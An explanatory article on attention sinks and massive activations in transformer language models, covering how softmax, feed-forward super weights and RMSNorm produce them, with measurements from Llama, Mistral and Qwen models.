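# Attention sinks and massive activations in transformer language models, and why newlines can trigger them

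## What attention sinks and massive activations are

Attention sinks and massive activations occur in transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of the model's attention regardless of its meaning. A massive activation is a single number in the model's internal representation of a token that is roughly a thousand or more times larger than the numbers typically around it. The two usually occur at the same tokens. In some models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, those tokens can include a newline or a full stop as well as the start of the text.

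According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, attention sinks and massive activations affect storing a model's numbers at lower precision, pruning parts of a model, and deciding which parts of a long text a model can drop from memory. Both also make it harder for researchers to understand a model from its attention patterns or internal vectors.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

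A language model starts by cutting text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or characters such as the newline. Many models also put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of the text. The model then looks up a vector of d numbers for each token in an embedding table, with d = 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. This vector, called the token's hidden state, changes as it passes through the model, which uses the final version to predict the next token.

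The vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 2 7B. Each layer consists of two blocks: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues give the formulas for the Llama family, whose design many later open models follow. If hᵢ is a token's hidden state before block i, and Fᵢ is the computation inside that block, then

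hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(RMSNorm(hᵢ))

Each block adds its output to the hidden state instead of overwriting it. The hidden state at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all blocks so far, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. This matters for massive activations because a very large number that an early block adds to the stream stays there until a later block subtracts it.

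RMSNorm is the step that rescales a hidden state before a block reads it:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The normalized vector always has length √d, which is 64 in Llama 2 7B, so a block receives the direction of the hidden state but not its length. (Real models also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, which can be folded into the block's weights.) This design is called pre-norm because it normalizes the block's input and leaves the residual stream unchanged. It therefore doesn't limit the scale of the stream, whereas the older post-norm design keeps that scale fixed by normalizing the stream after adding each block's output.

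The feed-forward block of a Llama model takes the normalized vector x and computes

F(x) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x))

where the three W's are learned matrices, ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to z for large positive ones.

### Attention and its fixed total

An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. In each head, learned matrices turn every token's normalized hidden state into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query of token i with the key of token j, and the result is the attention logit:

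sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d_head

where d_head is the length of these shorter vectors. Llama models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so that the logit reflects the distance between the two tokens. Attention in these models is causal, which means that token i can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The softmax function turns the logits over those tokens into shares, and the head's output is the average of the values, weighted by the shares:

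Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ≤ᵢ exp(sᵢₘ)

oᵢ = Σⱼ≤ᵢ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Because softmax divides each term by the sum of all the terms, a query's shares always add up to 1, however low the logits are. If a query matches 100 tokens equally badly, with a logit of −4 for each, every token gets 1%, just as it would if every logit were +4, because only the differences between logits matter. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) point out in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that a head must therefore distribute all of its attention even when no token is worth reading.

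If one token with a logit of 2 joins the 100 tokens at −4, its term in the sum is e² ≈ 7.39. Each of the others contributes e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018, or 1.83 for all 100. The single token's share is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.83), about 80%, and each of the others gets about 0.2%. A modest logit is enough to take most of the attention, provided that the others are low. These numbers are invented, but Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in Llama 2 7B. They report in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that most logits between ordinary tokens are negative, while the logits toward the sink tokens are slightly positive.

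The sink token's share of attention shrinks as the context gets longer. With 1,000 other tokens at a logit of −4, a sink token with a logit of 2 receives only about 29% of the attention. It would need a logit of about 4.3 to get back to 80%.

### Counting sinks

An attention sink is a token that draws a great deal of attention but carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), treats this mismatch as the essential property. High attention alone does not make a token a sink. If a question asks for a date, for example, a head should put most of its attention on the date.

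A model has hundreds or thousands of heads, so researchers need a number that summarizes them. The most common one comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For each head they average the attention that the first token receives from all T tokens of a text, itself included:

α₁ = (1/T) · Σᵢ Aᵢ₁

Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink on the first token if α₁ is above 0.3. The sink ratio is the percentage of all heads in the model that pass this threshold. They use texts of 64 tokens. At that length, a head that spread its attention evenly over the tokens available at each position would score about 0.07, so the threshold is roughly four times that.

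| Model | Sink ratio, natural text | Sink ratio, random tokens | Sink ratio, one token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The column for random tokens is the best evidence that the first token's meaning matters little, though the 22-point drop in Mistral 7B suggests that the text's content has some effect in that model. Gu and colleagues found negligible differences between the 17 domains of the Pile, a large collection of training text, so the subject of the text hardly matters. Chat-tuned versions of the models score about the same as the originals, except for Mistral 7B, whose score falls to 88.3%.

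When a text consists of one token repeated, the Llama and Mistral models compute identical hidden states at every position, all with massive activations, and attention spreads across all the positions. The sink ratio is zero for these texts because it measures attention only to the first position. For the same reason, it would miss a sink on a later newline.

Gu and colleagues say that there is no principled way to find the best threshold, and that they chose 0.3 because it is strict and fairly insensitive to text length. The ratio still tends to fall as texts get longer, so comparisons need a fixed length. Su and colleagues instead count a token as a sink if the total attention it receives across the text exceeds a large multiple of the average token's, such as 1,000 times. Because the attention each token gives sums to 1, the average total received is also 1, and no token can receive more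 than the number of tokens in the text. No token in a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens can therefore reach that example threshold, and the same model can have sinks in nearly every head by Gu and colleagues' measure but none by Su and colleagues'.

### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues call a number in a model's hidden states a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude of all the hidden-state numbers for the same text at the same depth in the model. They measured the following values in two Llama models and in Mixtral 8x7B, a Mistral model that sends each token through only a few of its feed-forward networks.

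| Model | Median | Largest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2 | 2622.0 | 1547.0 | 802.0 | 477.3 | 156.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.4 | 1264.0 | 781.0 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 47.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.3 | 7100.0 | 5296.0 | 1014.5 | 467.8 | 302.8 |

The largest value is about 13,000 times the median in Llama 2 7B and about 24,000 times the median in Mixtral. In the much bigger Llama 2 70B, single values can exceed 15,000 in magnitude. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe their criterion as loose. For example, the fifth-largest value in Llama 2 7B is 156.9, which is above 100 but only about 800 times the median, and they count only four massive activations in this model. The cutoff is clear in Llama 2 13B, where the magnitudes drop from 781 to 51 with no values in between.

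Massive activations are also very rare. For a short sentence, Llama 2 7B has about 40,000 activations at each layer, and at most four are massive. These occur at up to two tokens, always in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of the hidden state, whatever the text. In Mixtral, the coordinates are 2070 and 3398. These fixed coordinates are a model's massive-activation dimensions, and the tokens where massive activations occur are its massive-activation tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call them "spike channels" and "spike tokens". They add that the affected dimensions spike together, in almost fixed proportions, and only between the first few layers and the last few.

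### Outlier features

Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier features, which model compression researchers had described two years earlier. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) were trying to run language models with 8-bit numbers, and found that certain coordinates of the hidden state held values too large for such coarse rounding. They defined an outlier feature as a coordinate with magnitudes of at least 6 that appears in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. They chose 6 empirically, because the model's predictions stopped getting worse when they handled every coordinate that reached it at higher precision.

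The hidden states at one depth form a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate. An outlier feature is a column in which many entries are fairly large, whereas a massive activation is a single entry. In a text of 4,096 tokens, an outlier feature has to be large at about 250 tokens or more, while Llama 2 7B has massive activations at two tokens.

Outlier features and massive activations also occur in different dimensions. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied Dettmers and colleagues' definition of outlier features to 100 long texts and found 10 in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of which was a massive-activation dimension. A method that searches for dimensions with large values at many tokens will therefore miss massive activations, although these are hundreds of times larger.

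### How researchers came across them

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues described the attention pattern in 2019, before it had its current name, in *What Does BERT Look At?*. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions at once and learns by filling in hidden words. BERT's input has a separator token at the end of each piece of text. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the attention went to the separators, compared with about one sixty-fourth if attention had been split evenly across a 128-token passage.

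Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to the separator works as a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing. They doubted that the separator collects a summary of the passage for other heads to read, because heads processing the separator put more than 90% of their attention on the separators themselves and so gathered almost nothing from the text. They also noticed that a head with a specific job attended to the separator when that job did not arise. In one head, for example, direct objects attended to their verbs, and words that were not nouns mostly attended to the separator. From layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to the separator hardly affected BERT's predictions.

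Researchers had meanwhile found unusually large values in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. According to Sun, Chen and colleagues, Timkey and van Schijndel found in 2021 that a few coordinates near the end of the network had values up to 3,000 and dominated standard measures of similarity between hidden states. Work from 2023 showed that the hidden state of GPT-2's first token grows much faster through the layers than those of other tokens.

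The term "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023), which addressed a memory problem in text generation. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and in a long conversation these outgrow the available memory. A sliding window, which keeps only the most recent tokens, limits memory use but fails as soon as the first tokens drop out of the window.

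Xiao and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the model's average surprise at each next token. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among five equally likely tokens. They ran Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. With a window of the 1,024 most recent tokens, perplexity was 5,158. With the book's first four tokens plus the 1,020 most recent ones, it was 5.40. The content of those four tokens is unlikely to help much in predicting the text on page 200. To test whether it mattered, Xiao and colleagues replaced them with four newlines, and perplexity was 5.60. This shows that almost any token will work in the first four positions, but not that newlines act as sinks elsewhere in Llama 2 13B's input.

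The softmax example shows why losing one token can do so much harm. With the sink present, each of the 100 ordinary tokens gets 0.2% of the attention. Without it, those tokens share all the attention and each gets 1%. Every ordinary token is then weighted five times as heavily in the head's output as it was in training, and the same happens in most heads of most layers.

How bad this gets depends on the model. Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on 400,000 tokens of books, with a total of 4,096 stored tokens for Llama 2 7B and 2,048 for the other models:

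| Model | Perplexity, recent tokens only | First token kept | First four tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Llama 2 7B and MPT-7B became useless without their first tokens, whereas Pythia and Falcon got worse by less than a factor of two. In three of the four models, a single token was enough to repair the damage. So although the finding about BERT suggests that small changes in the attention to a sink may barely affect a model's output, it does not follow that one can remove the sink.

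Sun, Chen and colleagues connected the two lines of work in 2024 by showing that attention concentrates on the tokens that carry massive activations. They also showed that in some models these include tokens other than the first.

### How common sinks are

Su and colleagues reviewed more than 200 studies and found sinks in almost every kind of transformer. One study they cite found that the first token receives more attention than any other in 98% of the heads of Llama and other widely used language models. This is a weaker condition than Gu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3, since a token can receive the most attention with a much smaller share. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average across layers and 83% in one layer, according to a measurement by Qiu and colleagues that Rizwan and colleagues quote.

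Even small models have attention sinks. Gu and colleagues found them in Pythia-14M, which has only 14 million parameters. Sinks also occur in transformers that process images, where attention collects on patches of plain background, and models that take both images and text have both image and text sinks. Su and colleagues also describe sinks in mixture-of-experts models, which are built like Mixtral. In one of these, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sinks depend on a handful of the feed-forward networks, and removing three of the 6,144 ruins the model.

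Attention sinks also appear in newer models. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, tested several recent families and counted a sink as formed at the first layer where at least half of the heads pass the 0.3 threshold. Sinks formed in Qwen2.5, Qwen3, GLM-4 and GLM-Z1. In Qwen3, they formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40. Hybrid models replace many of their softmax layers with linear attention, which takes less compute, but the remaining softmax layers still have sinks. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists the first token, newlines, full stops, commas and function words such as "the" and "of" among these sinks. In these models, sinks are less closely linked to large activations, and the token with the largest activation changes more often from one layer to the next.

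Some developers now try to design models without sinks. Su and colleagues list several examples. Qwen3-Next applies a learned gate to the output of attention, LongCat-Flash was trained with a penalty on sinks and massive activations, and GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash give each head a learned bias to absorb spare attention. The bias does not seem to have eliminated sinks in GPT-OSS, where Yang and Song still measured one on the first token and strengthened it by altering the hidden states in an earlier layer.

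## How a feed-forward block creates a massive activation

In most of the models researchers have examined, massive activations appear suddenly. A token's hidden state looks ordinary for the first few layers, and then a feed-forward block adds values in the hundreds or thousands to a few of its coordinates. Those values stay almost constant until one or more late blocks cancel them.

### The rise, the plateau and the fall

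Sun, Chen and colleagues tracked the three largest values in the hidden state across layers, averaging over 100 texts of 4,096 tokens. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations appear in the output of layer 2 and remain nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. In Llama 2 13B, they appear at layer 4 of 40.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues use the term step-up block for an early block whose output introduces the massive activations into the residual stream, and step-down block for a late block that removes them. A step-down block's output is about as large as the massive activations but has the opposite sign, so the sum returns to the normal range. The massive activations persist between these blocks because the residual stream keeps whatever a block adds to it, and the intermediate blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates.

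Sun, Canziani and colleagues count each layer's attention and feed-forward parts as separate blocks, so a model with 32 layers has 64 blocks. Attention blocks have odd numbers and feed-forward blocks have even numbers, so block 4 is the feed-forward block of layer 2.

| Model | Blocks | Step-up blocks | Step-down blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 (layer 2) | 62 (layer 31) |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 (layer 4) | 78, 79 (layers 39, 40) |
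| Llama 3 8B | 64 | 4 (layer 2) | 64 (layer 32) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 (layers 4, 5) | 54, 55 (layers 27, 28) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 (layer 5) | 90, 92, 94, 95 (layers 45 to 48) |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 (layer 7) | 70, 72 (layers 35, 36) |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 (layer 7) | 79 (layer 40) |

The step-up position for Llama 3 8B follows *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024), which traced the rise to the feed-forward block of layer 2. Every step-up block in the table is a feed-forward block in the first fifth of the network. The step-down blocks include an attention block in four of the seven models, and in Qwen3 14B the only step-down block is an attention block.

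It is less clear why models cancel the values. Training probably favours cancelling them because the final hidden state passes through one more RMSNorm before the model predicts the next token, and a leftover value of 2,500 would take up nearly all of the normalized vector. The cancellation may also explain why massive activations seem to arise a second time at the first token in the last two layers, which *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports but does not explain. The paper's main example is Qwen3-4B. In the closely related Qwen3-8B, the last two layers contain the step-down blocks, whose outputs are as large as the values they cancel.

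Some models follow a different pattern. Oh and colleagues found that in Google's Gemma 2, which normalizes each block's output before adding it to the stream, the largest values grow steadily and then shrink. Microsoft's Phi-3 models have the usual early jump, followed by a few smaller ones.

### Inside the step-up block

Oh and colleagues checked each intermediate result in the first three layers of Llama 3 8B, using the BOS token as input. The first massive value appeared inside the feed-forward block of layer 2, before the block multiplied its intermediate vector by W_down.

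That intermediate vector has 11,008 coordinates in Llama 2 7B, usually called neurons. Let gᵢ and uᵢ be the i-th rows of W_gate and W_up, and let x be the normalized hidden state. Neuron i then has the value

zᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · x) · (uᵢ · x)

and coordinate k of the block's output is a weighted sum of all the neurons:

F(x)ₖ = Σᵢ Dₖᵢ zᵢ

where Dₖᵢ is the entry of W_down that connects neuron i to output coordinate k. This design, in which one projection of x passes through SiLU and multiplies another, is called SwiGLU.

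SiLU maps 10 to 9.9995, but 1 to 0.73 and −10 to about −0.0005. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared the vectors before and after SiLU for the tokens of 1,024 sentences of web text. In the step-up and step-down blocks of Llama 2 7B, the vectors of massive-activation tokens kept almost the same direction and length. For these tokens one can therefore leave SiLU out:

F(x)ₖ ≈ Σᵢ Dₖᵢ (gᵢ · x)(uᵢ · x) = xᵀUₖx, with Uₖ = Σᵢ Dₖᵢ gᵢuᵢᵀ

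Each term multiplies two projections of the same vector, so doubling x would quadruple the output. An expression of this kind is a quadratic form. Its value doesn't change if one replaces Uₖ with its symmetric part, Sₖ = (Uₖ + Uₖᵀ)/2, and a symmetric matrix splits into perpendicular directions sⱼ of length 1 (its eigenvectors), each with a strength λⱼ (its eigenvalue):

xᵀSₖx = Σⱼ λⱼ (sⱼ · x)²

For most output coordinates of Llama 2 7B, no eigenvalue stands out. For the massive-activation dimensions, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than all the others, so a single term is enough. Writing λₖ for that eigenvalue and s for its eigenvector,

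F(x)ₖ ≈ λₖ (s · x)²

Sun, Canziani and colleagues call a block that works like this a directional quadratic amplifier, and s is its trigger direction. Since x has length √d and s has length 1, their product is √d · cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Squaring it gives

F(x)ₖ ≈ λₖ · d · cos²θ

The last line of the paper's derivation has λ√d · cos θ instead. This must be a slip, because the line before it still contains the square. The difference doesn't affect the rest of the argument.

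### How the output depends on the angle

Suppose that a perfectly aligned token receives 2,500 in some coordinate of Llama 2 7B. With d = 4,096, λ would be about 0.61. Other angles then give:

| Angle θ | cos²θ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 2,500 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 1,875 |
| 45° | 0.5 | 1,250 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 625 |
| 80° | 0.030 | 75 |
| 85° | 0.0076 | 19 |
| 89° | 0.0003 | 0.8 |

The output falls slowly at first as a token's angle from the trigger direction grows. At 45° it is still half the maximum, and it only drops below 100, the usual minimum for a massive activation, at about 78°. A random direction is very unlikely to fall within that range, because in 4,096 dimensions nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to any given one. For a random direction, cos²θ averages 1/4,096, which corresponds to an angle of about 89° and an output of 0.61. A token at 60° has a projection onto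 s 32 times as large as that of a typical random direction, and because the projection is squared, its output is about 1,000 times as large.

This calculation doesn't prove that ordinary tokens stay far from s, because hidden states aren't random directions. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that the vast majority of tokens have a negligible projection onto s. The first token reaches the trigger direction in almost every text, and newlines and full stops also reach it in some models, because early attention blocks process these tokens differently from the rest.

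The formula also gives the same result for x and −x, but the real block does not. When a token points away from gᵢ, the input to SiLU is strongly negative and the output is near zero, so only tokens pointing toward gᵢ along the trigger direction are amplified.

### Why the same few dimensions rise together

Each output coordinate has its own matrix Uₖ, whose overall size shows how strongly the block can amplify that coordinate. Sun, Canziani and colleagues computed this size for every coordinate in every feed-forward block of Llama 2 7B. Only the massive-activation dimensions had exceptionally large matrices, and only in the step-up and step-down blocks. In Llama 3 8B, the dimensions with exceptionally large matrices are 788, 1384 and 4062. For all other coordinates, λ is too small, so even a perfectly aligned token leaves them at ordinary values.

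The massive-activation dimensions also share nearly the same trigger direction. A token that aligns with s for one of them does so for all, which is why they rise together. Their ratios stay fixed for the same reason. If two dimensions k and m have the same s, then

F(x)ₖ / F(x)ₘ ≈ λₖ / λₘ

and the angle drops out. The sign comes from λ, since the square can't be negative.

Measurements from two years earlier by Sun, Chen and colleagues fit this well. Across 100 texts, the two largest activations in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, with standard deviations of 141.0 and 83.0. Each standard deviation is 5.5% of the corresponding mean's magnitude, as one would expect if the two values grow and shrink together.

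The four massive activations listed earlier for Llama 2 7B are stronger evidence. If the larger two (2,622 and 1,547) belong to one token and the smaller two (802 and 477.3) to another, the ratio between the two values is 1.69 for the first token and 1.68 for the second, even though the first token's values are more than three times as large. By the quadratic formula, the second token's projection onto s would be about 55% of the first's, because √(802/2,622) ≈ 0.55.

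The fixed ratios also make the hidden states of massive-activation tokens point in the same direction, since a few coordinates make up nearly all of their length. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* reports this shared direction in almost all current language models, regardless of the text the tokens represent.

### Super weights

Two papers from 2024 had already found parts of this mechanism by looking for individual weights that a model needs in order to work. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting a single weight in the original Llama 7B to zero ruins the model. They call such a weight a super weight. It is always an entry of W_down, usually in an early layer, and most of the models they examined have no more than three.

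One prompt is enough to find the weight. If output coordinate k of W_down and neuron i both have huge values, then a single product dominates the sum, F(x)ₖ ≈ Dₖᵢ zᵢ, and the weight is in row k, column i. Yu and colleagues then set it to zero and repeat the search until no large spikes remain.

They tested Llama 7B on seven multiple-choice and word-prediction tasks and two collections of text:

| Change to Llama 7B | Mean accuracy | Perplexity, C4 | Perplexity, WikiText-2 |
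|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 7.08 | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 763.65 | 1211.11 |
| The other 7,000 largest weights set to zero | 69.2% | 7.57 | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 476.23 | 720.57 |

A weight's size is therefore a poor measure of its importance. Removing all of the 7,000 weights, some of which are larger than the super weight, lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. Removing the super weight also shifts the model's predictions towards common function words and punctuation. After the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, but without the super weight its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

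Removing the super weight shrank the massive activation by 75%, so this one weight produces most of it. Yu and colleagues then removed the weight but restored the activation, to test whether losing the activation explains the damage. By their calculation, this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The true figure may be lower, because two of the seven scores match the intact model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Over the other five tasks, the recovery is about 31%. Either way, most of the damage remains, so the super weight must do something besides creating the massive activation. It may also affect the same coordinate at ordinary tokens, since W_down is the same for every token.

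Oh and colleagues looked at the other end of the neuron. They ranked the neurons in the step-up layer by their values for the BOS token, and called the matching rows of W_gate and W_up massive weights. The two papers arrive at the same neurons:

| Model | Layer | Top neuron (Oh and colleagues) | Super weights: output dimension, neuron (Yu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 7890 | 2533, 7890 |
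| Llama 2 13B | 4 | 7678 | 4743, 7678 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 7310 | 2070, 7310 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3 | 808 | 525, 1113 and 1693, all from 808 |

Yu and colleagues number layers from 0, so their layer 1 is layer 2 here. Sun, Chen and colleagues had already identified dimensions 2533 and 4743 among the massive-activation dimensions in the two Llama models.

The super weight and the trigger direction thus belong to the same neuron. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in the massive-activation dimensions, W_down has abnormally large entries for certain neurons, and that gᵢ and uᵢ are nearly parallel for those neurons. If one neuron dominates, Uₖ ≈ Dₖᵢ gᵢuᵢᵀ. If gᵢ and uᵢ also point the same way, Sₖ has a single nonzero eigenvalue, Dₖᵢ‖gᵢ‖‖uᵢ‖, with gᵢ as its direction. If they were perpendicular, Sₖ would have two nonzero eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign, and no single trigger direction.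 The neuron's rows of W_gate and W_up determine which tokens trigger it, and the super weight determines how much of its value reaches dimension k.

Phi-3-mini is the clearest example of dimensions rising together. Its neuron 808 feeds three dimensions through three super weights. Each dimension receives the neuron's activation multiplied by a different constant, so the neuron's contributions to them keep the same ratios in every text.

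Oh and colleagues also tested how much depends on these neurons. In one test, they zeroed the top five neurons' rows in the gate and up matrices. In the other, they kept those rows and zeroed all the others in both matrices.

| Model | WikiText perplexity, intact | Top five removed | Only top five kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.75 | 104.57 | 10.15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.68 | 11135.81 | 3.47 |
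| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.41 | 1785.56 | 2.47 |

In Llama 3 8B, the rows of the top five neurons make up only 0.0005% of the model's parameters. Keeping them and discarding thousands of others lowered mean accuracy on five tasks from 73.0% to 71.0%, while discarding only the five lowered it to 39.4%. In Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters, a single neuron in the step-up block was enough for nearly normal accuracy. The block therefore seems to contribute to these tasks mostly by creating the massive activation. With only five neurons, Llama 3 70B's accuracy drops from 80.1% to 59.4%, which is worse than its perplexity suggests. Oh and colleagues found that Llama models of this size need about 30. In Gemma 2, they could zero both matrices without noticeable harm.

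In mixture-of-experts models, a router chooses which of a block's feed-forward networks, called experts, process each token. At layer 2 of Mixtral, the router gives expert 4, which holds the massive weights, a far higher probability than the other experts for the BOS token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* likewise reports, more generally, that a very small number of experts produce extreme values in their W_down outputs.

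A few weights can break a model, but training only those weights doesn't seem to work well. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) describes failed attempts to train between 100 and 8,192 of the largest such weights while freezing the rest of the model. Experiments that also trained their immediate neighbours in the matrix failed too.

### The Massive Emergence Layer

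Shi and colleagues call the layer where massive activations first appear the Massive Emergence Layer. In Qwen3-4B, it was the seventh layer for every input they tested, including questions, mathematics, logic problems and open-ended text, with lengths from about 10 to over 1,000 tokens. They also report layer 7 for Qwen3 8B and layer 4 for Qwen2.5 7B. These agree with the step-up blocks 14 and 8 that Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified.

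Their account adds a role for the learned gain in RMSNorm, the number by which a real model multiplies each coordinate after rescaling. With the gain w included, the feed-forward block reads

w ⊙ √d · h / ‖h‖

and this vector no longer has a fixed length. If most of a token's hidden state lies in coordinates with a gain of 3, its vector comes out about three times as long as that of a token whose coordinates have a gain of 1. A quadratic amplifier turns that factor of 3 into a factor of 9.

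Shi and colleagues found this kind of selective lengthening in Qwen3-4B. Before layer 7, the RMSNorm in front of the feed-forward block treated the first token and the others about equally. At layer 7, it produced a much longer vector for the first token, with more of the squared length in the high-gain coordinates. The quadratic formula already includes this effect, because folding the gain into W_gate and W_up, as in the derivation above, makes it part of λ and s. The measurement shows that some of the amplification comes from the RMSNorm, which isn't visible once the gain is folded in.

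Shi and colleagues removed either the RMSNorm or the feed-forward block from layer 7 to separate their contributions. Without the RMSNorm, the massive activation still appeared and persisted, but it was much smaller. When they removed the feed-forward block instead, large values still arose in the middle layers but then faded. They conclude that the feed-forward block is the main source of the massive activation and that the RMSNorm mostly sets its scale.

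The second result weakens their broader claim that massive activations emerge at only one layer, because other layers evidently produced some large values without that one. Other models also have more than one source. Qwen2.5 7B has two step-up blocks, and Yu and colleagues found super weights in four different layers of OLMo-7B, all contributing to dimension 269. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute massive activations to "one or two early blocks", which describes most models better than a single layer does.

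Findings also differ for the Llama 3 family. Shi and colleagues place the Massive Emergence Layer at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7 in its instruction-tuned version, but Oh and colleagues found massive weights at layer 2 in both versions of Llama 3 8B. The two generations may differ, but a shift between a base model and its tuned version would be unusual, since Yu and colleagues found super weights at the same coordinates before and after instruction tuning in the models they compared. The layer in Llama 3.1 8B remains uncertain.

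### Other feed-forward designs

The quadratic amplifier explains how existing Llama models produce massive activations. To test whether SwiGLU is necessary for them, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing only the feed-forward design. One version used the older two-layer block with GELU, a smooth function similar to SiLU. Another replaced each feed-forward block with a single matrix, and a third used an additional attention block instead.

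| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3818 |
| GELU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3369 |
| Single matrix | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

(The sink ratio here counts a head if any token in the first half of the text passes the 0.3 threshold, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with Gu and colleagues' figures.)

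All four designs produced large activations and attention sinks. A GELU block doesn't multiply two projections of its input, so for large inputs its output grows linearly with the projection rather than quadratically. Even so, its peak activation was only 12% lower than with SwiGLU. GPT-2, which also uses GELU, has activations of up to 3,000. Squaring is therefore one way to produce a massive activation in a single step, but models can also learn to produce massive activations without it.

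With a single matrix or attention alone, the values build up over several layers and peak at less than a fifth of the SwiGLU figure. Yet the SwiGLU model, which has the largest activations, has the lowest sink ratio of the four. Increasing an activation beyond some point evidently doesn't attract more attention.

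## How a massive activation draws attention to its token

RMSNorm rescales every hidden state to the same length before the attention block, so a massive activation of 2,622 can't make a key or an attention logit thousands of times larger than usual. The activation affects attention by fixing the direction of the rescaled vector.

### RMSNorm and two dominant values

RMSNorm sets a vector's length to √d. No coordinate can be larger than the vector's length, so Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that no normalized coordinate can exceed √d, which is 64 in Llama 2 7B.

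The four massive activations that Sun, Chen and colleagues listed for this model come close to it. Suppose that one token has the values 2,622 and 1,547 and that the rest of its hidden state is negligible. Then

‖h‖ ≈ √(2,622² + 1,547²) ≈ 3,044

and RMSNorm multiplies every coordinate by 64 / 3,044 ≈ 0.021. For a second token with the values 802 and 477.3, the length is about 933 and the factor is 0.069.

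| | Larger value | Smaller value | An ordinary 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token, before RMSNorm | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 |
| First token, after RMSNorm | 55.1 | 32.5 | 0.004 |
| Second token, before RMSNorm | 802 | 477.3 | 0.2 |
| Second token, after RMSNorm | 55.0 | 32.7 | 0.014 |

After normalization, the two tokens' large values differ by less than 1%, and their other coordinates shrink to almost nothing. RMSNorm would turn a value of 0.2 into 0.5 in an ordinary token whose values have a root mean square of 0.4, but into less than 0.005 in a token that also contains the value 2,622. An attention head can therefore read very little of what the early layers stored about the token in those other coordinates.

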